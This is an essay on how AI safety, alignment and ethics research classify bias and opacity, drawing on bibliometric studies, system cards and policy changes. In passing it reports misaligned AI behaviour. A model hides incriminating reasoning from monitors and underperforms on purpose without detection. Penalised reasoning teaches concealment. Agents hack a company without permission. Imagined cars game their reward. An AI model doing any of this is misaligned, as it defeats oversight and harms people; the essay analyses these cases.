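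RLHF's success in reducing insults is better evidence of a common cause, because it came from replacing a poor objective with a closer proxy for what people wanted, much as a better prediction target improved the hospital's algorithm. The experiments on emergent misalignment offer a different kind of evidence, since training on insecure code seems to have made models discriminate more.

A fairly simple experiment could test whether human feedback can remove dialect prejudice. A developer could add many pairs of texts that differ only in dialect to the human feedback data, and have raters reward the model for judging both writers alike. The developer would then test the model on new kinds of decisions. If the prejudice fell there too, it probably survived in GPT-3.5 because the model's developer hadn't trained against it. If the model learned to treat the training pairs equally but still favored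 speakers of one dialect when judging job applicants, human feedback may be the wrong remedy for this kind of bias, or at least not enough on its own.

Even if the method worked, its effect would depend on what the raters wanted. An employer who preferred not to hire people who speak African American English could use the same pairs of texts and reward the opposite answers.

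## Where do researchers, companies and governments place bias and opacity?

Either an alignment team or a fairness team could run the experiment on dialect prejudice. Most alignment researchers say they work in AI safety, while most fairness researchers say they work in AI ethics. Researchers in several studies have tried to measure how far apart the two fields are, but they had to decide in advance which topics belong to each.

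### Who writes papers with whom?

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They kept papers that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model discard those that weren't about either subject, which left 6,442. A paper with only safety keywords counted as pure safety, one with only ethics keywords as pure ethics, and the rest as mixed. Only 609 papers, or 9.5%, were mixed.

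They then linked co-authors, leaving out anyone with only one paper, and report that 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same field. The figure was 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers.

It may seem odd that the overall figure is higher than both of its parts. The numbers fit together if the calculation leaves out authors of mixed work. Suppose there are 1,000 collaborations between pairs of safety researchers. If these make up 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations, there must be about 361 between the two fields. If those 361 make up the other 31.8% of ethics researchers' collaborations, there must be about 773 between pairs of ethics researchers. The overall share is then

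(1000 + 773) / (1000 + 773 + 361) ≈ 83.1%

The most quoted figure seems to describe only specialists, so it probably leaves out the people most likely to connect the fields. In the network, 51% of authors were mixed, but one keyword from the other list was enough to make an author mixed, so this doesn't mean that half of them work in both fields.

Roytburg and Miller also counted the co-authorship steps between researchers. Within five steps, 16.9% of safety researchers' pairings with ethics researchers are connected, compared with 21.5% if the labels were random, so there is a real gap between the groups. However, only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers are connected within five steps, compared with 23.6% of pairs of safety researchers. By this measure, ethics researchers are slightly further from one another than from safety researchers, perhaps because they come from more varied disciplines.

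The study describes the links between the fields as fragile because 58.0% of the shortest routes from one field to the other pass through the best-connected 1% of authors. But when the researchers shuffled the labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of the dependence on a few people comes from the network's overall shape.

People can work in separate groups without holding opposite sets of opinions. Bristow and colleagues list many questions on which people concerned about AI disagree, including whether AI will soon do most economically useful work, whether the power of AI companies is undemocratic, and whether open-source models will be dangerous. Someone could combine the answers in almost any way. Bristow and colleagues don't survey how many people hold each combination, but they accept that the two communities have often had little real contact, which fits the co-authorship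 figures.

### Do the fields discuss each other's work?

Researchers may read people they never write with, so co-authorship can't settle whether the two fields engage with each other's work. Roytburg and Miller chose not to study citations, which they consider a noisier sign of engagement. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) come closer to an answer in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*. They collected 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers, including preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers, and used a language model to check whether each paper referred to the other field. The model found no reference in 75% of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers.

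The model also scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how seriously it engaged with the other field and on how far it combined the two fields' ideas. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classed 95.4% of papers as "disengaged", meaning they scored below 3 on both scales.

A low score doesn't show a deliberate refusal to deal with the tensions between the fields, though that is how they describe disengagement. There is no particular reason to discuss superintelligence in a study of a hospital's algorithm, or racism in a paper on making image classifiers resist noise. The scores are also somewhat subjective. When the researchers scored a sample themselves, their agreement with the model was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for combining ideas, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's explanations and changed some of their own scores, so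 the later figures aren't an independent check.

Of the 163 papers that did engage with the other field, the researchers found that 59 tried to build something useful to both. About 31% of those 59 dealt with moral reasoning, compared with 10% of the disengaged papers. None dealt with resistance to adversarial attacks, compared with 20% of the disengaged papers. Constructive engagement thus tends to concern Gabriel's normative question of which values a system should follow. Another 32 papers mainly attacked the other field, and ethics papers were over four times as likely as safety papers to do this.

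### Classifying bias and opacity

The studies differ in how they classify the two complaints.

| Study | Bias | Opacity |
|---|---|---|
| Roytburg and Miller | Ethics keywords | Interpretability and black-box models are safety keywords, while transparency is on both lists in some form |
| Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) | Mainly a concern of ethics papers | A concern of both fields |
| Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone* | None of the eight types of risk | Part of "lack of monitoring", a type of safety risk |
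| Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?* | Ethics, unless a paper treats it mainly as a problem of highly capable systems | Safety for highly capable models, a separate class for narrower ones, and ethics for explanations to affected people |

In a 2025 review, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh tried to find out what AI safety researchers study. On 1 November 2023 they searched two large databases of academic papers. They also followed up references from eleven influential papers, and ended with 383 papers. The largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data. A few papers discussed human extinction, but most addressed practical faults in existing systems. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh conclude that people are wrong to associate AI safety mainly with existential risk.

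The review is good evidence that self-described safety researchers study opacity, but it can't show that they ignore bias. Its database searches returned only papers that used some form of the words "safe", "robust" or "align", so a fairness study that used none of them could appear only if another paper led to it. The review also excluded work on one narrow application unless it held broader lessons, which might have ruled out the study of the hospital's algorithm.

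Silva and Oduro used language models to classify a much larger set of papers, 69,290 from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, by title and abstract. Safety papers grew from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of that year's papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). Ethics papers grew from 318 to 1,213 and stayed between 5% and 7% of each year's papers. So safety research didn't obviously displace ethics research as it grew, although ethics fell to 4.2% of papers at the general machine learning and language conferences.

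The researchers had defined most work on bias as ethics, so they also looked for discussion of race in ways that didn't depend on that classification. Of 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none named Black or African-diaspora communities. Of 254 papers that focused on race, only three described racial harm in the language of safety. Some of the others found that filters for toxic text, which safety researchers might regard as their own tools, penalise speakers of African American English, but still presented this as an ethics problem.

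Silva and Oduro conclude that whether a harm is treated as a catastrophe or a mere bias depends on who is harmed, not on how severe the harm is. Their best evidence is the papers on toxicity filters. The lack of references to Black communities is harder to interpret, because most safety papers don't mention people at all. Only 11.3% of safety abstracts refer to any harm to people or social groups, compared with 77.8% of ethics abstracts, and an abstract about a new way to label a network's internal features would be unlikely to name a community. Silva and Oduro could fairly answer that a field meant to protect people ought to mention them more often. Few of the safety papers focus on catastrophes either, with only 28 mainly about controlling AI systems, deception by models, dangerous capabilities or biological risks.

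The imbalance is clearer for opacity. The study found 761 safety papers on interpretability, more than on any other safety topic. It found 31 ethics papers on explanations for affected people and 70 on ways for them to challenge a decision or change its outcome. These counts exclude work on explaining narrower models, such as the bank's, because the study puts that work in a separate class. Even so, researchers at these conferences seem to give far more attention to helping engineers understand language models than to helping the refused mortgage applicant understand the bank's decision.

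### What companies put under each heading

When AI companies release a new model, they usually publish a system card, a long document about the model's tests and risks. In the contents pages of two of Anthropic's cards, "Bias and integrity evaluations" is a section of a chapter that also covers child safety and mental health. The alignment assessment is a separate chapter, with a chapter on the safety of agents in between.

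The bias section takes up about six pages in one card and five in the other. In both, Anthropic divides it into political even-handedness, election integrity and the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, which tests whether a model falls back on social stereotypes when a question doesn't contain the answer. The benchmark takes up about two pages in each card, so more than half of each bias section concerns politics and elections rather than unequal treatment of social groups.

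Alignment also matters to decisions under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in a way that bias doesn't seem to. The policy sets rules for handling the most dangerous capabilities and behaviour of the company's models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 discusses alignment risk under this policy and reports that Opus 5 shows no new worrying alignment properties compared with an earlier, more capable model. The possible danger is a model that acts against people's wishes, much as in the narrow definitions of alignment.

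OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) opens with the seven things the company considers most important about the launch. They include hacking ability, resistance to users who try to get round the model's rules, and behaviour in high-risk conversations. None of the seven is about bias, though the summary doesn't list every test.

Alignment is listed separately among the seven. OpenAI reports that Astra is better than its predecessor at respecting security boundaries and doing only what people have authorised. In a simulation using more than 54,000 of the company's coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor. A model could do well on both measures and still rank job applicants unfairly.

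The seven also include one form of opacity, which is opacity to the developer. OpenAI says Astra has become harder to monitor. It has more control over its written reasoning than its predecessor and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told it to do badly on purpose without being caught, it succeeded. The summary doesn't mention opacity to the people affected by the model's decisions.

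The heading under which a developer places bias can affect what happens after a bad test result. Many developers have frameworks that require them to act when a model reaches a certain level of dangerous capability. OpenAI, for instance, restricted even its own staff's use of Astra because of the model's hacking ability. According to Silva and Oduro, most such frameworks have no trigger for discrimination. A company can therefore publish a poor score on a bias test without its framework requiring a response.

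Two companies do include discrimination in their frameworks. The chip maker Nvidia's framework covers "unlawful discrimination at scale", which triggers a compulsory review by an independent ethics committee. The framework of Cohere, which makes language models, covers harm from ordinary use, including discriminatory outcomes. Discrimination is hard to fit into a framework built around dangerous abilities, since a model may discriminate because it is bad at judging people.

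### Bias moves down the official lists

Some official bodies have grouped bias with loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which a large panel of experts wrote for governments that had attended an AI safety summit, sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Its part on malfunctions has sections on bias, unreliable systems and loss of control. Roytburg and Miller say that such reports have largely neglected bias and fairness, but this one seems to be an exception. The 2026 edition keeps the three groups but no longer has a separate section on bias.

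The UK's AI Safety Institute helped to run the secretariat for the *International AI Safety Report*. In February 2025, a few weeks after the report came out, the British government renamed the institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Yet the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, also said the institute's work wouldn't change. If he was right, the institute had not focused on bias before either.

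Bristow and colleagues had objected to reserving the word "safety" for human extinction, since a person whom the police wrongly suspect because of a biased system might well call that a safety issue. That objection is harder to make about "security", which suggests enemies and attacks. The new name therefore removed an argument for including bias, whether or not any work stopped.

The United States dropped both the safety and fairness labels in 2025. In March, *Wired* reported that the National Institute of Standards and Technology had sent a new agreement to the partners of its AI Safety Institute. The agreement no longer mentioned AI safety, responsible AI or AI fairness, and it asked partners to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". In June, the government renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

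In July, President Trump signed an order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. In the order, "bias" chiefly means political slant, and "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" are among the ideas listed as objectionable in a model's answers. A developer who trained a model to avoid racial stereotypes might be reducing bias as fairness researchers define it and, according to the order's supporters, adding political bias.

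The two senses overlap, though, because the order's objections include discrimination by race or sex. The hiring models that favoured Black and female candidates in Karvonen and Marks's tests would be biased in either sense.

The American sense of the word soon mattered to companies. Fortune (2025) reported that the new purchasing rules had helped make complaints of bias a serious business risk for AI developers. That November, Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) described political even-handedness as "the lens through which we train and evaluate for bias in Claude". Anthropic's system cards show that the company also tests for stereotypes, so the quotation overstates the change. But someone who read only that a company had measured bias could easily be mistaken about which kind.

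The European Union made discrimination less prominent in its code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which developers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. The first draft, in November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk alongside cyberattacks and loss of control. The final version, in July 2025, lists four risks that developers of the most advanced models must always assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It covers discrimination only through a general duty to look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights.

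The EU still addresses biased decisions through separate rules in the AI Act for high-risk uses, including credit scoring and hiring, which require developers to examine their training data for possible bias. These rules apply to the bank's model because of how the bank uses it, which fits the view that alignment is a set of context-specific problems. The EU also addresses opacity in more than one place. The code's chapter on transparency mostly covers the documents that developers must keep for regulators and for companies that build on their models, while the Act gives people a right to an explanation of some high-risk decisions.

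### Did the labels make a difference?

The British and American governments changed the names and priorities of their AI safety institutes while they were turning against AI regulation in general. Three days before the British renaming, both declined to sign an international declaration at a summit in Paris that called for AI to be inclusive and sustainable. Ministers who had already lost interest in bias would choose a name that left it out, so the new name may be a result of that loss of interest and not a cause. These cases therefore don't establish that separating bias from safety leads governments to neglect bias.

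The American case suggests that classing bias as a safety problem wouldn't be enough to protect it from political attack. The new agreement removed safety and fairness together, though both were part of the safety institute's programme. The label could still help under a government less hostile to both subjects, which might keep bias if it were harder to separate from the rest.

The European case is easier to learn from, because the draft and the final code both interpret the same law. We still can't tell why discrimination was moved, since companies, governments and campaigners all pressed for changes while the experts were writing. But we can ask what effect the move had. Developers who follow this part of the code must assess the four listed risks, while they decide for themselves whether discrimination by their models is a systemic risk. If few decide that it is, the list will have made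 a difference. Companies' own frameworks suggest that few will, since Silva and Oduro name only Nvidia and Cohere as having included discrimination when no list required it.

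## Does a broad definition clarify these problems or dilute them?

If developers mostly check for the risks on an official list, people who worry about discrimination have a reason to want a word like "safety" or "alignment" to cover it, because that would make discrimination harder to leave off the next list. Others think using one word for both unfair loans and human extinction will help with neither problem.

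### The case for a broad field

The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend a broad definition in detail in *What Is AI Safety?* They use conceptual engineering, asking what concept of AI safety it would be best to have, regardless of what people now mean by the phrase. Under their proposed definition, the Safety Conception, research belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development or use of AI systems. This includes work on both biased lending and AI takeover.

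Harding and Kirk-Giannini expect many AI safety researchers to agree with this if asked, but they think those researchers often work with a different concept in practice. One such concept, the Catastrophic Conception, limits the field mainly to catastrophes from future systems. Another, the Engineering Conception, limits it to research that uses safety engineering methods, such as listing hazards and estimating their likelihood. They judge all three conceptions by how well each explains why the main research programmes in AI safety belong together and how well it helps to reduce the harm AI does.

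They think the Catastrophic Conception explains the field poorly. Most technical work in AI safety consists of experiments on existing models, and research on interpretability or resistance to attack is not especially about catastrophe. The Catastrophic Conception also obscures the causes that catastrophic and lesser harms share. A language model can write both hate speech and instructions for a bomb because its training text contained such things. The Engineering Conception would exclude philosophical work on whether intelligent agents have reason to seek power.

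This is a fair criticism of the two rivals, but a common aim is a weak reason to group problems into one field. Cancer specialists and road engineers both try to prevent early deaths, but they work in different fields. Common causes are a better reason, but not every harm shares them. For example, hate speech in training data doesn't explain the harm done by the hospital algorithm, which ranked patients by cost.

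Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities to show that their concept would reduce harm. The first chooses projects by how much harm of any kind they are likely to prevent, and governments consult its members on the same basis. The second considers only catastrophes from future systems, and the third considers only projects that use engineering methods. They argue that the first community should prevent the most harm because the other two rule out useful projects before anyone has compared them.

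Harding and Kirk-Giannini respond to the worry that the unrestricted community would neglect catastrophes. They argue that work on catastrophes would lose only its automatic priority, and that the community would still put it first if it prevented more harm than other work. They suspect that it doesn't prevent more harm.

This comparison is too favorable to the unrestricted community, which does best because its members choose projects well, and no definition can make people do that. A real community with a broad definition might neglect extinction risk because bias is easier to measure, or neglect bias because its donors fear extinction. The comparison also counts only the harm that AI safety researchers prevent. If they work on catastrophes while fairness researchers work on bias in lending, the two groups together may prevent as much harm as one group that works on both.

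Harding and Kirk-Giannini could answer that governments ask "AI safety" experts for advice, so a narrow definition of the field leaves fairness researchers out of the discussion. That is probably their best point. But governments could also invite fairness researchers without redefining the field.

### From "safety" to "alignment"

Only some of this discussion of safety applies to alignment. The method applies, since we can also ask which concept of alignment would be best to have. The point about common causes applies too. The hospital's algorithm and the boat that never finished its race both followed poor proxies, and a definition of alignment that excluded bias would make this shared cause easier to miss.

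The argument about harm carries over less well, because alignment is agreement with a standard, and a system can meet somebody's standard while doing a great deal of harm. Inchul Yum argued in 2024 that progress on alignment is likely to make AI more dangerous overall, because malicious people will find aligned systems easier to control. Kirk-Giannini is sceptical of this in his reply, *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, but if "aligned" simply meant "harmless", Yum's claim would be a contradiction. People therefore need some term for a system that does what its operator wants, even if they also have a broader one.

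Someone who adopts the Safety Conception may still have a narrower view of opacity than someone who defines alignment broadly. Harding and Kirk-Giannini leave some research on transparency outside AI safety because it doesn't aim to reduce harm. For example, research could help the woman whom the bank was right to refuse a mortgage understand or challenge the decision without improving the bank's model. They similarly see accountability as mainly a matter of justice for people whom AI systems have harmed. A broad definition of alignment could include the woman's complaint, since a standard can require explanations as well as harmlessness.

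### How "safety" grew

*Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) cites Harding and Kirk-Giannini and traces how the meaning of "safety" has changed, but doesn't defend a definition of its own. It uses the psychologist Nick Haslam's idea of concept creep, the gradual expansion of words connected with harm. Creep is vertical when a word comes to cover milder cases and horizontal when it comes to cover new kinds of case. "Bullying", for instance, once meant intentional and repeated aggression by stronger children against weaker ones. People now also use it for single or unintentional acts, which is vertical creep, and for adults who shun a colleague, which is horizontal.

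Fearnley and Habli start from the engineers' concept of safety, on which a system is safe if it poses no unacceptable risk to human health, property or the environment. Algorithmic bias and the loss of control over a superintelligence are both horizontal additions to that concept. This is awkward for the view that bias researchers took a word that properly belonged to people worried about extinction, because both groups have stretched it by the engineers' standard.

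Fearnley and Habli see two advantages in the broader meaning of "safe". People who assess risks will consider more of them, and may notice how they interact. They also expect better safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The writer of a safety case will now have to specify which harms it covers. This second advantage is a little odd, because engineers could have specified the harms all along, and they have to now only because the word has become less informative.

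The main drawback they describe is quarrelling within the field. They quote the philosopher John Tasioulas, who complained that the declaration from the 2023 AI summit in Britain had stretched safety to include "pretty much all values under the sun". They also think some boundaries between fields are worth keeping because these help settle who is responsible for what. They warn that if everything is a safety issue, the word "safety" may have no practical use.

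### Extinction and fair loans

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about extinction from AI for many years, made a similar complaint. Albergotti (2024) reports in *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* that Yudkowsky said stopping AI from killing everyone and getting banks' AI to lend fairly are projects that need different names. They are different risks, and he thinks it is usually wiser to think about different problems differently.

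Yudkowsky is right that these problems need different names, but they can also share a broader one. Measles and diabetes are both called diseases, and doctors still treat them differently. To show that the shared name is harmful, he would have to show that it leads people to overlook the differences.

Albergotti, then Semafor's technology editor, offers a more practical reason. He asks readers to imagine that the US workplace safety agency had to prevent discrimination, retrain workers who lose their jobs and cut carbon emissions, as well as prevent injuries. No agency could do all that well, so he thinks people should not put every effect of AI under one term. This is a good argument for dividing the work, but people working on different problems can still use one term for all of them. A police force can have separate teams for fraud and murder while calling both crimes.

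Alondra Nelson, who led the work on the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, told Albergotti that early work on safe algorithms always used a broad definition, and that the people who wanted to narrow it were the newcomers. Albergotti disagrees. He believes that for most of the previous decade "AI safety" was the informal term of a small group concerned about catastrophe. Both could be right about different groups of people, and we couldn't use either history to decide which usage is better.

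The forum post *OpenAI's Alignment Plan is not S.M.A.R.T* argues that a broad definition dilutes the term "alignment" itself. It says a model that keeps giving toxic and biased answers is not misaligned, because the goal of alignment is to keep AI from killing everyone. The author fears "Alignment-washing", in which a company extends the word to problems it is good at solving and then takes credit for progress on the one that matters.

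If a company announced that it had doubled its alignment staff, and nearly all the new people worked on preventing offensive jokes, anyone worried about AI takeover would have reason to feel misled. But a narrow definition can also mislead. Harding and Kirk-Giannini fear that if "safety" refers only to future catastrophes, developers will talk about safety while resisting regulation of the harm they do now. In either case, requiring the company to say how many people work on each problem would help.

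Paul Christiano, whose definition of intent alignment is one of the narrowest, replied to the post. He said alignment had never meant only that AI doesn't kill everyone, and that the early definitions he knew were all broader. He also strongly criticized a definition he attributed to Yudkowsky, under which alignment covers all the research needed for advanced AI to have good results in the real world. Under that definition, nobody can say whether a project is alignment research without first working out what good results require. Christiano thinks people should define the problem they want to work on and then argue that it matters, instead of defining alignment as whatever turns out to matter.

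This strong objection applies to definitions on both sides. Someone who defined alignment as whatever makes AI good for society would face it just as Yudkowsky does. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's definition does better, although it is broad. We would need a view about the welfare of the people the bank's model affects to decide whether the model is misaligned, but we can understand the claim that it is misaligned without one.

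### Inoffensive chatbots

Christiano also worries about a public backlash. In 2022, he warned that companies were using alignment techniques to make extremely cautious and inoffensive chatbots. People who found these chatbots annoying might come to think that alignment just means making AI inoffensive, and turn against research that could help prevent a catastrophe. He put the total risk of an irreversible catastrophe, such as extinction, at around 10–20%.

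He counted present systems as misaligned when they did things their designers didn't want. But he argued that alignment gives developers control over what their systems do, and that how they use this control is a separate matter. One company might use it to build a chatbot that refuses to discuss politics, while another might build one that discusses politics constantly.

This makes the backlash a problem for narrow definitions too. Training a chatbot not to insult people is an example of getting a system to do what its developer wants, so defining alignment as intent alignment wouldn't stop the public from associating alignment with that kind of training.

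Later events partly fit Christiano's fear. Someone who attended a meeting of a White House advisory committee in 2024 told Albergotti that "AI safety" might become another name for what conservatives call "woke AI". In February 2025, Vice President J.D. Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and the US government later dropped the words "safety" and "fairness" together. But Vance contrasted safety with opportunity, which suggests that he objected to caution in general. He might have objected just as much to a narrower word for preventing catastrophes.

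Separate names might not prevent the confusion, because the ethics and safety communities have had different names for years and their opponents still mix them up. *Alignment and Safety Part One*, a post by someone who works in the field, jokes that future historians will struggle with this. People in AI ethics mistake safety researchers for accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, while accelerationists mistake safety researchers for ethicists.

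### Where does a broad definition stop?

Some critics think a broad definition excludes nothing. In *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2020) argue that a theory with no boundaries is empty, and that if every harmful surprise counts as misalignment, then all technology is misaligned. Cattle farming would count, for example, because farmers raised more cattle to meet demand for meat, and the methane from the cattle warms the planet.

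They illustrate the kind of misalignment they do want to include with a fleet of self-driving cars that learn from experience on the road. The designers give the cars a reward with three parts:

R = c₁ · safety + c₂ · usefulness + c₃ · comfort

The cars' reward combines safety, usefulness and comfort, with constants setting how much each counts. Safety falls when there is an accident, usefulness when a car drives below the legal speed, and comfort when the ride is jerky. One day all the cars stop and their passengers get out. The cars then lock their doors and drive along the motorway at exactly the legal speed, which earns them a high reward because the designers forgot to include carrying people in it.

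Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors call misalignment strategic if the system changes the world in the course of maximising its reward, and agnostic if the system only learns patterns in the world and its effects come later. Netflix's recommendation system, for example, learned what viewers like, and binge-watching followed its launch. They prove that learning from a given set of data, without acting on the world, is never strategic. They classify systems that learn this way as safe, and say that any disaster these systems cause later is either a side effect or malicious use, and so not an AI problem.

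This gives alignment a clear boundary, but puts it in the wrong place for bias. The hospital's algorithm learned from past records and changed nothing in the hospital during its training, so it would count as agnostic and therefore safe. Yet sick Black patients missed out on extra care because of the scores it gave them, which was not a distant side effect like the methane. Predictive policing software is harder to classify because its predictions influence the arrest records it later learns from.

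LaCroix draws the boundary differently, by requiring that somebody delegate a task to an AI system. This excludes the cattle example but includes the hospital one. A definition can therefore be broad enough to include bias without covering every unwelcome effect of technology.

Großmann makes a related objection about time. Suppose an AI system had invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000, and its users had been delighted. If language models then did severe harm decades later, anyone who judged alignment by results would have to call the system misaligned. Großmann compares this with hindsight in negligence cases, where a court is supposed to ask what a person could have known when she acted, not just whether things went badly. For the same reason, he wants people to fix the target for alignment in advance, so that others can test a claim of misalignment.

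That seems right, and it counts against some broad definitions. Social Judiciousness, for example, sets no date by which undesirable social trends must appear. But a broad definition can include a standard that people set beforehand. Before turning its model on, the bank could commit to treating equally reliable applicants alike, whatever else is true of them. The bank wouldn't have to foresee every way the model might fail. A model that marked people down for their dialect would break the commitment even if nobody at the bank had thought about dialect.

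Narrow definitions need the same precaution because, as Großmann notes, people can easily reconstruct intentions afterwards. After bad press, a bank that never cared about the district might announce that it had always intended to treat everyone equally. People would then start to call its model misaligned, although neither the model nor the bank's original attitude had changed.

Outcomes are still important under Großmann's argument. A bad outcome doesn't prove that a system is misaligned, but it is often the first sign. Obermeyer and colleagues found what was wrong with the hospital's algorithm by looking at who was ill.

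### Does "alignment" hide the politics?

Critics concerned about injustice worry more about overlooking who holds power than about losing focus on extinction. Aaron Snoswell, writing in The Conversation in 2023, said that treating alignment as a technical problem "puts power in the wrong place". He thinks public debate and democratic institutions, not technologists, should determine which risks and values count. He also objects that the idea of alignment presents AI companies as guardians against rogue AI, when the same companies develop systems that may well do harm.

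Describing biased decisions as misalignment may obscure who is responsible for them. If a newspaper reports that a bank's model "was misaligned", readers may imagine a machine that went wrong by itself. They are more likely to ask who approved the model if they read that the bank turned away reliable applicants from one district.

Smart and colleagues describe how a company can benefit from the word "alignment". The European Parliament gives people access to its archives through Anthropic's language models. According to Smart and colleagues, it chose them because Anthropic claimed that its training method makes them value-aligned, though nobody had independently evaluated the method. They also cite critics who call "alignment" an empty signifier, a term that expresses an aspiration but has no agreed meaning. If these critics are right, a buyer who is told that a model is aligned may not realise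 how little that says about the model.

Snoswell mainly objects to a narrow use of the word "alignment". He describes alignment research as mostly concerned with hypothetical future systems and wants attention to present harms, working conditions and the economics of AI. LaCroix wants this too, and gets it by defining alignment broadly enough to include governance. Snoswell also accepts that alignment research may be useful. The hospital's patients needed somebody to change what the algorithm predicted, which was a technical job even though the inequality behind it was not a technical problem.

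Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, makes a criticism that a broader definition doesn't answer so easily. He was responding to politicians who had begun to include present harms under "AI safety", and he thinks doing so can tame a political demand. He compares this to the Truman administration's attempt to protect Black Americans from white mobs. Drawing on the political scientist Naomi Murakawa, he says the administration promised safety from "lawless" violence, which implied that lawful violence was acceptable. Reformers modernised the police instead of challenging what the police did. Chen fears that AI's critics will similarly end up with audits and risk reports, and lose the chance to challenge surveillance or the treatment of workers.

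Predictive policing shows how this might happen. A police department that accepted a broad duty to align its software could survey crime victims, publish its error rates and hold a consultation. The residents of North might then get better predictions when they wanted none. The word "alignment" may encourage this, because people normally speak of aligning something they intend to keep.

But a definition doesn't have to presuppose that the system will stay in use. If the standard includes the residents' claim that no software should direct patrols, no version of the software meets it, and the department can comply only by switching it off. One way to raise this at the start is to ask, as LaCroix does, whose interests determine whether a system should exist. Chen's warning is more convincing as a prediction about how officials will behave than as an objection to a broad definition. He supports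 it with one historical analogy, from which we can't judge how likely the outcome is.

### Can a fix for one aim hinder another?

Jha and colleagues argue that the aims people group under "alignment" compete, so progress on one can set back another. This is a difficulty for anyone who wants a single term. One of their main examples is hallucination, a language model's tendency to make things up. People worried about misinformation will want models to hallucinate less, but those worried about AI takeover may object that this makes models more competent and therefore better able to deceive the people who oversee them.

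The example is weaker than it first appears. Jha and colleagues leave it to future research to measure how often methods that reduce hallucination also increase the abilities a model would need to scheme. They also cite OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini as models that got better at mathematics but hallucinated more than GPT-4.5. So hallucination doesn't always fall as competence rises.

Developers might also reduce hallucination by training a model to admit when it doesn't know something. People worried about takeover should welcome this, though it might make them a little uneasy, since a model has to know something about itself to recognise what it doesn't know. But it's far from obvious that they should oppose the training for that reason.

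A better example in the same paper concerns a model's written reasoning. Suppose an employer penalises a hiring model whenever its reasoning mentions race. The reasoning will soon look fine, but Jha and colleagues cite evidence that such penalties can teach a model to hide its intent while the unwanted behaviour continues. Making the model look acceptable then conflicts with finding out what it does. Job applicants and people worried about AI takeover both need reasoning that shows what influenced the model.

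Jha and colleagues conclude that no single ideal could unify aims that conflict in this way, but that doesn't follow. A drug may lower a patient's blood pressure and damage her kidneys. Both effects matter to her health, and that doesn't mean there is no such thing as health. They compare the aims to being red all over and green all over. Nothing can be both at once, but a model might be fair, reliable and under control, even if some ways of making it fairer also made it harder to control.

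Because alignment goals can conflict, the claim "we made the model more aligned" can conceal a loss. Jha and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act refers both to alignment with human intent and to evaluating models, but doesn't distinguish between these aims when it discusses audits. An auditor might therefore test whether a model can copy itself to another computer when the regulator wanted to know whether it discriminates.

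They recommend that large conferences separate the branches of alignment research and choose reviewers for each. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think research on social harms and research on catastrophes should appear at the same venues, and that AI companies should not have separate ethics and safety teams. The two proposals for conferences are compatible, because one conference could accept both kinds of paper and still have someone who understands fairness criteria review the papers about lending.

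### Three ways to name the problems

People who accept some of these complaints could change their vocabulary in several ways. They could keep a broad term and name its subtypes, as Korinek and Balwit do with direct and social alignment. Jha and colleagues similarly ask researchers to use qualified terms such as "preference alignment". People could also reserve "alignment" for a narrow problem within a wider class, as Nyrup proposes, or avoid general terms and say what they mean each time. Anthony Aguirre, who directs the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with existential risk, told Albergotti that people who are talking about deepfakes should say "deepfakes".

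The table applies each approach to five cases, using Korinek and Balwit's subtypes for the broad term and Nyrup's proposal for the narrow one. It assumes the hospital wanted to find its sickest patients.

| Case | Broad term with subtypes | Narrow term in a wider class | No general term |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hospital's algorithm ranks patients by cost | Direct and social misalignment | Misalignment | The algorithm predicts cost instead of illness |
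| A bank adopts a model because it keeps a district out | Direct alignment, social misalignment | Aligned with the bank, whose interests conflict with the applicants' | The bank discriminates |
| A bank can't explain a correct refusal | Needs a further subtype | A delegation problem | The bank gives no reasons |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Direct and social misalignment | Misalignment | AI agents hack a company without permission |
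| Training on insecure code makes a model discriminate | Direct and social misalignment | Misalignment | The model discriminates after training on insecure code |

For the hospital, the plain description is the most useful because it shows the engineers what to change. "Misalignment" shows only that something is wrong with the objective. The plain description is also best for the bank that wants to keep the district out, because it identifies who did what. The narrow term works worst here, because the bank could truthfully advertise its model as aligned. With the broad term, the bank could still advertise direct alignment, but anyone who knew the vocabulary would ask about the other kind.

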